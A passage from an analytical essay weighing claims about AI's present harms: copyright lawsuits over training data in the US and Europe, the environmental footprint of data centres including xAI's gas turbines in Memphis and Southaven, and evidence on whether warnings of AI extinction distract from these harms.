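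The department also argued that having to pay for licences would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage, as Albanese (2026) describes in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*. That is a reason for Congress to consider changing the law, but a weak reason to call the copying fair, since most companies would be more competitive if they didn't have to pay their suppliers. The filing does not bind Stein, but it complicates Osborne's call to regulate under existing laws, because the government's lawyers say existing law already permits the training.

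### The same novel in Europe

The European Union has a specific exception instead of a general test of fairness. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns, trends and other information. The person doing the mining must have lawful access to the work and may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires. Copyright owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, which they should do in machine-readable form for works online. Universities and other research organisations have a separate exception, from which owners cannot opt out.

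The pirated thriller fails this test whether or not the novelist opted out, because the developer never had lawful access to it. The novelist could sue over the download, but she could not claim the fixed sums available in America. A German court, for example, might award her what a reasonable licence would have cost.

If the developer had bought the e-book, the legality of the copying would depend on whether the author had opted out. An author has to reserve her rights before the copying happens and in the right form. In 2021 LAION, a German nonprofit, copied a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke while assembling a dataset that developers use to train image generators. The picture agency's website prohibited automated copying in its terms of use, but in December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg held that these terms, written in ordinary English, had not been machine-readable at the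 time.

Even a developer that buys a text lawfully may not have the right to let a model memorise it. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that this was itself a form of copying. The court reasoned that the exception for copying a text in order to analyse it does not apply when the model retains the text, because that goes beyond analysis. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible when ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in reply to simple requests. The judgment was not final and did not set the amount of damages.

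A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge, Joanna Smith, held that the model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs because it did not store or reproduce them. The court applied English law, as England is outside the EU, but the facts also differed. GEMA showed that ChatGPT could reproduce particular lyrics, whereas Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion contained its photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over generated images that carried its watermark. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal the copyright ruling.

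Getty had also dropped its main claim during the trial, because it had no evidence that Stability trained the model in Britain. Copyright law is national, so a developer can avoid a strict country's rules by training elsewhere. The EU has tried to close this gap with its AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. Recital 106, an explanatory passage in the Act, extends this requirement to any such model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, contrasts this passage with the American government's position. But a recital only helps courts interpret a law and creates no duties. The opt-out requirement is also new, so Europe has already had to add to its older copyright law.

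### Consent, pay and licences

Many authors object to AI training whatever the courts decide. They point out that companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars needed their books, took them without asking and paid nothing. Developers reply that people have always learned from books without owing the author anything beyond the price of a copy, and that the models are useful to many people, including writers. This reply is stronger when the developer bought the book than when it took the book from a pirate library.

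Developers also say they could never negotiate with everyone who has written something online. That is true for millions of blog posts and forum comments, but less so for books and newspapers. In 2024 News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, agreed a deal with OpenAI that the *Journal* valued at more than $250 million over five years. The same year, the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book, half of a $5,000 fee, for a three-year licence to train on their work. The Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency, a talent agency, argue in a brief that such licences are workable, according to Hendrix.

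It is unclear whether the existence of licences helps authors in court. An author can argue that unlicensed training deprived her of a fee, but she can demand a fee only if the developer needs permission, which is what the court has to decide. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost licence fees for roughly this reason. In the Ross case, however, Bibas did count harm to a potential market for training data. If Stein or an appeals court agrees with Bibas, every licensing deal will strengthen the case against companies that train without a licence.

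### How much infringement is established?

| Case | Has a court found copyright infringement? | How settled is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic (US) | Fair use did not excuse the pirated library; training was fair use | Settled for $1.5 billion before trial |
| Kadrey v. Meta (US) | Not for training | The ruling left open a claim that Meta shared pirated files while downloading them |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (US) | Yes, for training on headnotes | Upheld on appeal; Ross wants a rehearing |
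| OpenAI litigation (US) | Not yet | Awaiting a ruling on fair use |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Germany) | Yes, for memorised lyrics and their output | First-instance judgment, open to appeal |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI (England) | No | Getty has permission to appeal |

Osborne's charge of infringement is strongest against companies that built collections from pirate libraries. Alsup rejected Anthropic's defence of this practice, the potential liability led to a $1.5 billion settlement, and European law offers no obvious excuse. The charge also has support where a model reproduces protected text. The claim that training a chatbot on lawfully acquired books infringes copyright is still an allegation, and the American rulings so far mostly go against it.

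## Environmental damage from data centres

Osborne also counts environmental damage among AI's present harms. Most of it comes from data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models.

Burning coal or gas to power data centres emits carbon dioxide, which warms the planet wherever it is released. On-site generators also pollute the air nearby. Cooling can take water from rivers or aquifers that other people depend on, and making the chips uses energy, water and toxic chemicals. Reducing one kind of damage can make another worse. For example, evaporative cooling uses less electricity than refrigeration but more water.

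### Electricity and emissions

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, slightly more than Japan uses today, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Their share of the world's electricity would rise from 1.5 per cent to about 3 per cent.

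These figures cover everything running in a data centre, including the storage, networking and cooling equipment that the IEA lists in *Energy demand from AI*. They include video streaming, online banking and other services that need no AI, so they exceed AI's consumption. They leave out the energy that factories use to make the equipment.

AI accounts for much of the growth in data centres' electricity demand. That demand rose by 17 per cent in 2025, while global electricity demand rose by 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Demand from AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent, the trade publication Enlit reports.

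Data centres' carbon dioxide emissions depend on how power companies generate the electricity they use. At roughly the world average of 450 grams per kilowatt-hour, generating 485 TWh would emit about 220 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or some 0.6 per cent of the world's emissions from energy, so data centres are a small part of climate change so far. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings still drove most of the growth in electricity demand in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026).

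The share is larger in the United States. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, estimated in December 2024 that American data centres had used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity. It expected the share to reach between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028. The range is wide because nobody knew how many AI chips companies would install or how hard they would run them.

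### The cost of a prompt and the cost of a site

Mittelstadt and Wachter complained in 2023 that companies did not publish the data needed to judge AI's environmental damage. Google has since published some. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), its researchers found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, less energy than watching nine seconds of television.

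Google's figure includes cooling and the machines the company keeps idle in case demand surges. It leaves out training, the internet connection and the user's own device. It is also a median for text prompts, so it doesn't show how much the heaviest requests use. Making a video, or having an agent work on a program for hours, can use far more.

A billion prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours each would use 240 megawatt-hours a day, or about 88 gigawatt-hours a year. That is a steady 10 megawatts, a load that one traditional data centre could handle.

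Training an AI model uses a lot of electricity before anyone sends it a prompt. Meta reported that training the largest version of its 2024 model Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million hours of chip time. At the chips' maximum power of 700 watts, that is about 22 GWh, roughly what a billion median prompts a day would use in three months. That figure excludes electricity for cooling, the rest of each server, and the experiments and failed attempts before the final training run. Few companies publish even this much about their newer models, so outsiders can only estimate how much of AI's electricity goes to training models and how much to running them.

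Figures for whole sites are much larger. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI, a research group that studies satellite images and permits, estimated in September 2026 that the site had 946 megawatts of IT power, the power its computing equipment can draw. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. No operating AI data centre had more IT power than Colossus 2 at the time. By November, Amazon and Anthropic's site in New Carlisle had overtaken it, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

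Colossus 2 would use about 8.3 TWh a year, excluding cooling, if it ran at full load all year. Its actual use is probably lower, since operators rarely keep every chip busy.

That is about 95 times as much as the billion daily prompts would take. Both figures can be right because a site like Colossus 2 does much more than answer short questions. With 8.3 TWh a year, it could answer about 95 billion of them a day, or more than 11 for every person alive. Companies build such sites largely for heavier work, and Epoch AI points out that the same data centre may be used to experiment with models, train them and run them for customers. The figure for a prompt is useful to someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot a question, but a town deciding whether to accept a data centre needs the figure for the site.

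### Water and hardware

Google's researchers estimated that the median prompt uses 0.26 millilitres of water, or five drops. A billion such prompts a day would use about 95 million litres a year, or 38 Olympic swimming pools. Google's figure covers only the water that cools the data centre, but many power stations also evaporate water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 800 billion more.

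The harm depends on where the water comes from. Using a million litres does more harm in a desert than beside a large river, so national totals are a poor guide. Memphis takes its drinking water from an aquifer. According to Fortune (2025), xAI was spending $80 million there on a water recycling plant, which could reduce its data centre's demand for fresh water.

Electricity figures also leave out the damage from making hardware. Microsoft reported in 2024 that its emissions had risen by 29 per cent since 2020, mainly because it was building more data centres. Suppliers emit carbon dioxide when they make the steel, concrete and chips, even if the site later runs on clean electricity.

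Companies replace AI chips after a few years, as faster ones appear. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* that generative AI could produce between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes of electronic waste in total from 2020 to 2030. People discard about 62 million tonnes of electronics every year, so AI's share would be small. The waste can still poison people who take old servers apart without protection.

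### The gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The best-documented local dispute concerns xAI's power supply. A data centre may wait years for a connection to the grid, and the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists this as a bottleneck. xAI avoided the wait by burning gas on site. It announced its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in June 2024 and soon began installing turbines. Wittenberg's *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (2025) reports that as many as 35 turbines ran without permits or controls on smog-forming pollution.

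The Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, requires a company to get a permit before it builds a major source of pollution. The permit normally sets strict limits on emissions. The local health department treated the turbines as temporary and allowed them to run without a permit for up to 364 days.

The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents opponents of the project, gives a timeline in *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. In April 2025 the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 turbines were running, but aerial thermal images showed more than 30 running. In July the health department granted a permit for 15. The permit required equipment that uses a catalyst to remove nitrogen oxides, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. By then xAI was removing the turbines that had no permit. In December a local board voted 6–1 to dismiss an appeal.

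Measurements of the effect on Memphis's air are mixed. At TIME's request, researchers at the University of Tennessee compared satellite data from before and after June 2024 and found that average nitrogen dioxide concentrations had risen by 3 per cent, and peak levels close to the site by 79 per cent. This comparison can't separate the turbines' effect from that of changes in weather or traffic, and a few bad days can greatly affect a peak. The city's own tests found no dangerous pollution, though critics questioned its methods, according to 512 Pixels' *‘Memphis Community Against Pollution’ Launching Air Quality Tests*. The evidence suggests that the average increase was small, but it doesn't rule out harmful spikes for the people living nearest the site.

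xAI then did much the same on a larger scale across the state line. In July 2025 its subsidiary MZX Tech bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply Colossus 2. Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that turbines on trailers were "mobile sources" and needed no permit if each stayed for 12 months or less. The company started with 18 in August 2025 and had 69 by July 2026.

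An inventory in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) puts the combined capacity of the 69 turbines at nearly 1,800 megawatts, about as much as two nuclear reactors. Only 14 had catalytic controls for nitrogen oxides, and the other 55 relied on injected water, which cools the flame and usually reduces emissions less. The Nashville radio station WPLN reported, using xAI's emissions data, that the turbines produce more nitrogen oxides than any other facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas.

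These gases irritate the lungs, worsen asthma and help form smog, the engineer Daniel Cohan told Scientific American. The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from a primary school, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Residents have also sued over the noise, which they say disrupts their sleep and lowers the value of their houses.

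In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency said that even portable turbines need permits. Mississippi's regulator replied that the decision still belonged to the states, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. In April the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and MZX Tech under a provision that lets private groups enforce the Clean Air Act. Its lawyers said that the 27 turbines then in dispute could each year emit a combined total of more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. These figures are maximums, so actual emissions may be lower.

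Whether the turbines need a permit depends largely on whether they count as one plant. The Act generally requires a permit if a plant of this type could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year. The 1,700 tons works out to about 63 tons for each of the 27 turbines, so each turbine alone would fall under the threshold, while the plant as a whole would emit almost seven times the threshold.

In June the US government asked the court to let it join the case and to dismiss the lawsuit, citing a Pentagon declaration, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. xAI later told an appeals court that the American military relied on xAI's chatbot Grok to choose targets in an ongoing conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The government was therefore trying to stop enforcement of an environmental law for national security reasons, which are unrelated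 to fears that AI will end humanity.

Mississippi's regulator reached its own agreement with the company on 30 July, accepting that the turbines had broken no state permitting rules and setting a date for each to stop. Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, reports that 13 could exceed the original 12-month limit because of delays to the permanent plant. Under the schedule, 42 of the 69 may run into 2027, the last of them until 14 July. The permanent plant will have 41 turbines and does have a permit, with stricter limits on emissions. It will still pollute, and a study released by SELC (2026) put the resulting damage to health at tens of millions of dollars.

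The federal court has so far sided with the NAACP. On 19 October it refused the government's request to end the case. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's own request to dismiss it and held that the turbines were not mobile sources (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). xAI had argued that it relied on the state's assurance, but Brown found that it did not bind the court. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

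If xAI loses, it could owe up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year. That may be less than the company would have lost by leaving a data centre of this size idle. The case supports Osborne's view that existing law covers some of AI's present harms. But the turbines had been running for more than a year when Brown ruled, so a judgment against xAI would come too late to protect the neighbours from that pollution.

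### Efficiency, clean power and savings elsewhere

AI companies point out that their systems are becoming more efficient. Google cut the energy its median prompt uses by a factor of 33 in a year, and the IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Total energy use has risen anyway. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity, they must have done about 15 times as much work. Efficiency also makes AI cheaper, which encourages people to use it more, and physics limits how far the energy a computation needs can fall. In the same report that describes these gains, the IEA projects that data centres' electricity use will nearly double by 2030.

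Companies also sign contracts to buy clean power. Typically, a company pays a wind or solar farm for as much electricity as its data centre uses and then reports lower emissions. But on a windless night, the data centre may still run on gas. A contract reduces emissions most when it pays for a wind or solar farm that nobody would otherwise have built.

Google reports that the carbon footprint of its median prompt fell by a factor of 44 and its energy use by a factor of 33, so emissions per unit of energy fell by about a quarter. This suggests that most of the improvement came from efficiency rather than from these contracts. A contract with a distant wind farm also cannot remove nitrogen oxides from the air in Southaven.

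AI may also reduce emissions elsewhere, such as by helping grid operators match supply to demand or finding waste in factories. The IEA estimated in 2025 that widespread use of existing applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 per cent in 2035, a reduction far larger than data centres' current emissions. But that estimate depends on many industries adopting these tools, and Eco-Business reports that adoption is lagging behind AI's own growth in demand. Many of the savings would also come from specialised software that needs little computing power. Saving fuel in a cement works justifies running the program that does it, but it doesn't offset the emissions of a video generator, which companies could switch off without losing those savings.

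## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Osborne argues that doom talk diverts attention from the harms he lists. "Attention" could mean public concern, newspaper coverage, funding or what legislators do, and each calls for different evidence.

| What might shift | What would show diversion | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People worry less about present harms after hearing warnings of extinction | Similar people who did not hear the warnings |
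| News coverage | Stories about present harms become rarer as doom stories multiply | What the same outlets would have printed instead |
| Money | Funders or researchers move from present harms to extinction | Where the money and time would otherwise have gone |
| Lawmaking | Measures on present harms stall while legislators deal with extinction | What the same legislators would have done with the time |

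The comparisons in the last column are hard to make. Coverage of data workers that fell during a wave of warnings may have been falling already, and coverage that held steady might have grown without the warnings.

Swoboda and colleagues rely on an analysis from late 2023 that used five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, critics' followers on Twitter, grants to organisations that work on present harms, and a comparison with environmentalism. Most of the evidence covers only the months after the first big warnings, so the analysis needs updating.

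### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

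One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The first experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi added the other two because they realised that people might be mixing likelihood and impact in their answers.

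In the first and third experiments, the headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

| Judgement about immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
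| AI could cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be large (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many, a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the +0.18 in Study 1 remained significant, and it counts against the distraction argument. The only result that supports the argument, the −0.42 in Study 2, narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and was not reproduced in Study 3. Study 3 was larger but not an exact repeat, since it had no British participants and each person rated every statement instead of one of each kind.

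In Study 3, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is odd if they took the catastrophe literally and suggests that a ten-point scale measures severity poorly.

Hoes called the existential fears "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper, so it would be hard to accuse the researchers of favouring the people who issue the warnings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises that phrase but treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

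Her caution is justified, because the control group read nothing. The experiments test whether reading about doom lowers concern about present harms, but not whether doom stories take the place of other stories, such as ones about data workers. The article also uses bias, misinformation and job losses as its main examples of immediate harm, rather than the labour conditions, copyright infringement and environmental damage on Osborne's list.

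The results are even weaker evidence about legislators. Participants read five headlines once and rated each risk on its own scale, so they could rate everything highly. A member of a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings to allocate and hears from staff and lobbyists for months. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

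The search data from 2023 mostly agree with the experiments. After that spring's warnings, people searched more often for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and "copyright". In a statistical model that allowed for general interest in AI, interest in existential risk mostly had no clear effect on these searches. Copyright, one of Osborne's three harms, was the main exception. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure fluctuates), searches for copyright fell by about 0.3. That is a modest effect, and many people who search for copyright are not thinking about AI. The model also assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely.

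Critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker also gained Twitter followers faster around the time of the warnings. Follower growth has since lost the most value as a measure, because many academics have left the platform. The 2024 experiments are a better guide to public concern.

### News coverage

News coverage matters because reporters uncovered many of these harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) stresses journalists' part in exposing discriminatory algorithms, and *Time* exposed harms in Kenyan data work in January 2023. If doom stories pushed such investigations out of the news, present harms could go unnoticed.

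To find out, someone would have to count each outlet's stories on extinction and on present harms before and after a wave of warnings, and estimate what editors would have run otherwise. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) offers a rough baseline, reporting that before chatbots appeared, news about AI dealt far more with productivity and efficiency than with governance or ethics. If editors would have kept to that pattern without doom talk, data workers would have gained little attention from its absence. North American news now emphasizes caution more than innovation or collaboration. But a cautionary story can be about extinction or about a biased hiring tool, so the change in tone does not show which subject gained coverage.

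Doom talk returned to the news in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and AI whistleblowers warned of grave risks to humanity (Jacobin, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, 2026). The distraction argument returned with it. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) objected that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI in war. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) followed ten days later. In this case the warnings gave critics an occasion to write about present harms, but three articles in left-wing outlets are weak, anecdotal evidence about the press as a whole.

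### Money and researchers' time

Research on extinction has attracted far more money than most critics of AI companies receive. Open Philanthropy's $336 million for alignment-focused research greatly exceeds the grants in the 2023 analysis, but those grants were growing. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. It gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's research institute, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

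Funders still support work on present harms. The two Ford grants from 2023 have ended, but in October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced a further $500 million over five years, under the name Humanity AI, for work on subjects such as democracy, education, labour and culture.

Research on extinction can be better funded than research on data work without having taken money from it. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell Labs, according to Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, and GiveWell recommends charities that hand out malaria nets. If Open Philanthropy's donors had never worried about AI, they would probably have paid for more nets before they paid anyone to inspect data-labelling firms. But government institutes in Britain and Canada back Britain's Alignment Project, and a ministry with a fixed budget for AI research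 might well have spent that public money on present harms instead.

Researchers' time is also limited. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, and ethics papers from 318 to 1,213. At the mainstream technical conferences, safety made up 6.4 per cent of papers in 2025 and ethics 4.2 per cent. Silva, who studies the neglect of harm to Black people, argues that safety has overshadowed ethics and moved the political focus away from harms that affect the public now.

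Few papers in either field are about the harms Osborne describes. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 58 were mainly about labour and data work, 190 about copyright, consent and the origin of data, and 33 about environmental and societal impact, while 1,778 were about fairness and discrimination. Ethics researchers' own interests therefore probably explain more of this neglect than talk of extinction does, although lawyers and sociologists who study data work often publish elsewhere.

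Few safety papers dealt directly with catastrophe. Only 28 of 2,182 were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by AI, dangerous AI capabilities or biological weapons. Most were about how models work inside, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave as intended. This count understates the amount of work on catastrophe, because safety researchers publish much of their work outside conferences.

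Many people who write AI safety papers would probably have done other technical work if the field had not grown. About 97 per cent of the safety papers appeared at technical conferences, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. Safety may still draw some researchers away from ethics, because a student choosing a first topic could have gone into either field.

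### Lawmaking

The claim that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms is most plausible in lawmaking, because a legislature chooses its subjects and has limited time to debate them, whereas courts have to deal with the cases people bring.

In the United States, policymakers still appeared to be paying attention to present harms in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction argument better. Of its four round tables on risk, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international processes and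 national governments were better placed to handle the wider harms. Swoboda and colleagues defend that choice by comparing it to a climate summit that prioritises global warming over habitat loss.

The American part of this evidence is badly out of date. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending its provisions on bias along with those on dangerous models.

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues take this as evidence that politicians still deal with present problems. In 2025 he signed a law on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models, and another on chatbots that act as companions. That autumn he also vetoed a bill that would have made data centres report their water use, because he was unsure how it would affect businesses. He had defended the 2024 veto partly by citing the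 burden on California's AI companies. In both vetoes, regulation competed with the industry's growth, and people who want either kind of rule have to overcome the same objection.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee still accepted that nobody can rule out catastrophic risks.

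The influence of advisers is harder to trace. Loi and colleagues report that a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. This shows that the fellowship gave an adviser access to a senator, but to show that it diverted attention, a critic would also have to find work on present harms that the senators dropped or delayed because of that access.

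The imbalance is clearest in the rules AI companies write for themselves. These policies list dangerous abilities that would require extra precautions, mainly helping with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, and escaping human control. Silva notes that most have no such trigger for racial discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover discriminatory harm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the broader worry that influential agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. But without the fear of catastrophe, companies might not have written these policies.

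### Is attention a fixed sum?

In Swoboda and colleagues' version of the distraction argument, the first step is that doom talk has four effects, from more hype and investment to laws for systems that don't exist yet. The second step is that these effects distract from present harms.

They object to the first step mainly because they think ChatGPT explains both the warnings and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. To show that companies also talk about present harms, they cite Google's chief executive, who in 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

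The Gemini example is weak because a company will respond to a scandal that hurts its brand even if it would rather talk about something else. The reconstruction also puts all four effects into one premise, so the critic has to defend more than the argument needs. A critic who gave up three of them could still argue that doom talk distracts from present harms by taking up legislators' time.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second step, replying that attention is "not always zero-sum", meaning that one concern can gain attention without another losing it. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers had taken the opposite view in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, arguing, like Calo, that attention is finite. They added that people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so a popular worry can crowd out others. But their examples of what AI doom might crowd out were climate change,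 nuclear war, pandemics and migration. Even if total attention is fixed, then, talk of extinction may draw it from those issues rather than from AI's present harms.

Suppose AI gets a share *a* of all attention, and present harms get a share *p* of the attention to AI. Present harms then get *a* × *p* of all attention. Doom talk lowers *p*, but it may raise *a* by getting more people interested in AI. Present harms get less attention overall only if *p* falls by a larger factor than *a* rises.

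In Silva's figures, ethics fell from 90 to 49 per cent of the papers on ethics and safety combined between 2020 and 2025. Its share of all papers still rose, from 4.6 to 6 per cent, because the two fields together grew so much. Ethics therefore grew faster than AI research as a whole. Its smaller share of the combined papers does not by itself show that safety crowded it out, though ethics might have grown even faster without safety.

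Some measures address both present harms and the risk of extinction. Confidentiality agreements silence many data workers and moderators, and in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements with its staff kept them from warning authorities about safety risks. A single law making such clauses unenforceable would protect both a moderator who reports an injury and an engineer who reports a dangerous model.

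Other measures against present harms compete with work on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning a dataset of biased and toxic material. That may make a chatbot less likely to insult people, but on some accounts of existential risk it would do nothing to stop a catastrophe, since an AI system could learn dangerous aims from polite text. An engineer cleaning the dataset has less time to find out what aims the system has learned. Cleaning can also conflict with the interests of data workers, who may have to read the toxic material.

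The overlap helps with some of Osborne's harms more than others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics and safety papers both deal with transparency about training data. Ethics researchers want to know whose work a company used, and safety researchers study what models memorise. Both kinds of knowledge could help a novelist prove that a model contains her book. Ethics papers cover labour conditions and environmental effects much more than safety papers do, so data workers and people living near a data centre can expect less help from safety research.

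Environmentalism, the last of the five strands from 2023, shows the same mixture. Climate change and air pollution often have the same cause, so replacing a gas turbine with solar panels reduces both. Fitting the turbine with a catalyst removes nitrogen oxides but leaves the carbon dioxide. Air pollution's share of deaths worldwide has fallen over the past three decades even as concern about the climate grew, but it might have fallen faster if campaigners had concentrated on air pollution. The comparison shows that two concerns can coexist, but it doesn't rule out that one draws effort away from the other.

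### When present harms add up

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to critics such as *Nature*'s editors, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. One possible connection is that present harms could lead to a catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that the effects of existing AI may make other existential risks worse.

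The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops this idea further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligence suddenly destroys or disempowers humanity. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions interact and weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

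Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario, set in 2040, of a collapse that no single AI system caused or aimed for. AI-made propaganda has wrecked public debate, insecure household devices have given hackers a way in, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust official information riot. Governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

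One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future for good. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. The pandemic did spread that way, but most economies recovered within a few years, partly because the same connections let vaccines and money cross borders. Kasirzadeh's scenario makes an unrecoverable collapse conceivable but doesn't show that it is likely.

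Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that such chains of events are too complex to predict, and replies that the complexity is realistic and that governments should monitor how disruptions combine. The advice is sensible, but researchers still have to find the thresholds at which society would become fragile, and Kasirzadeh leaves the computer simulations to future work.

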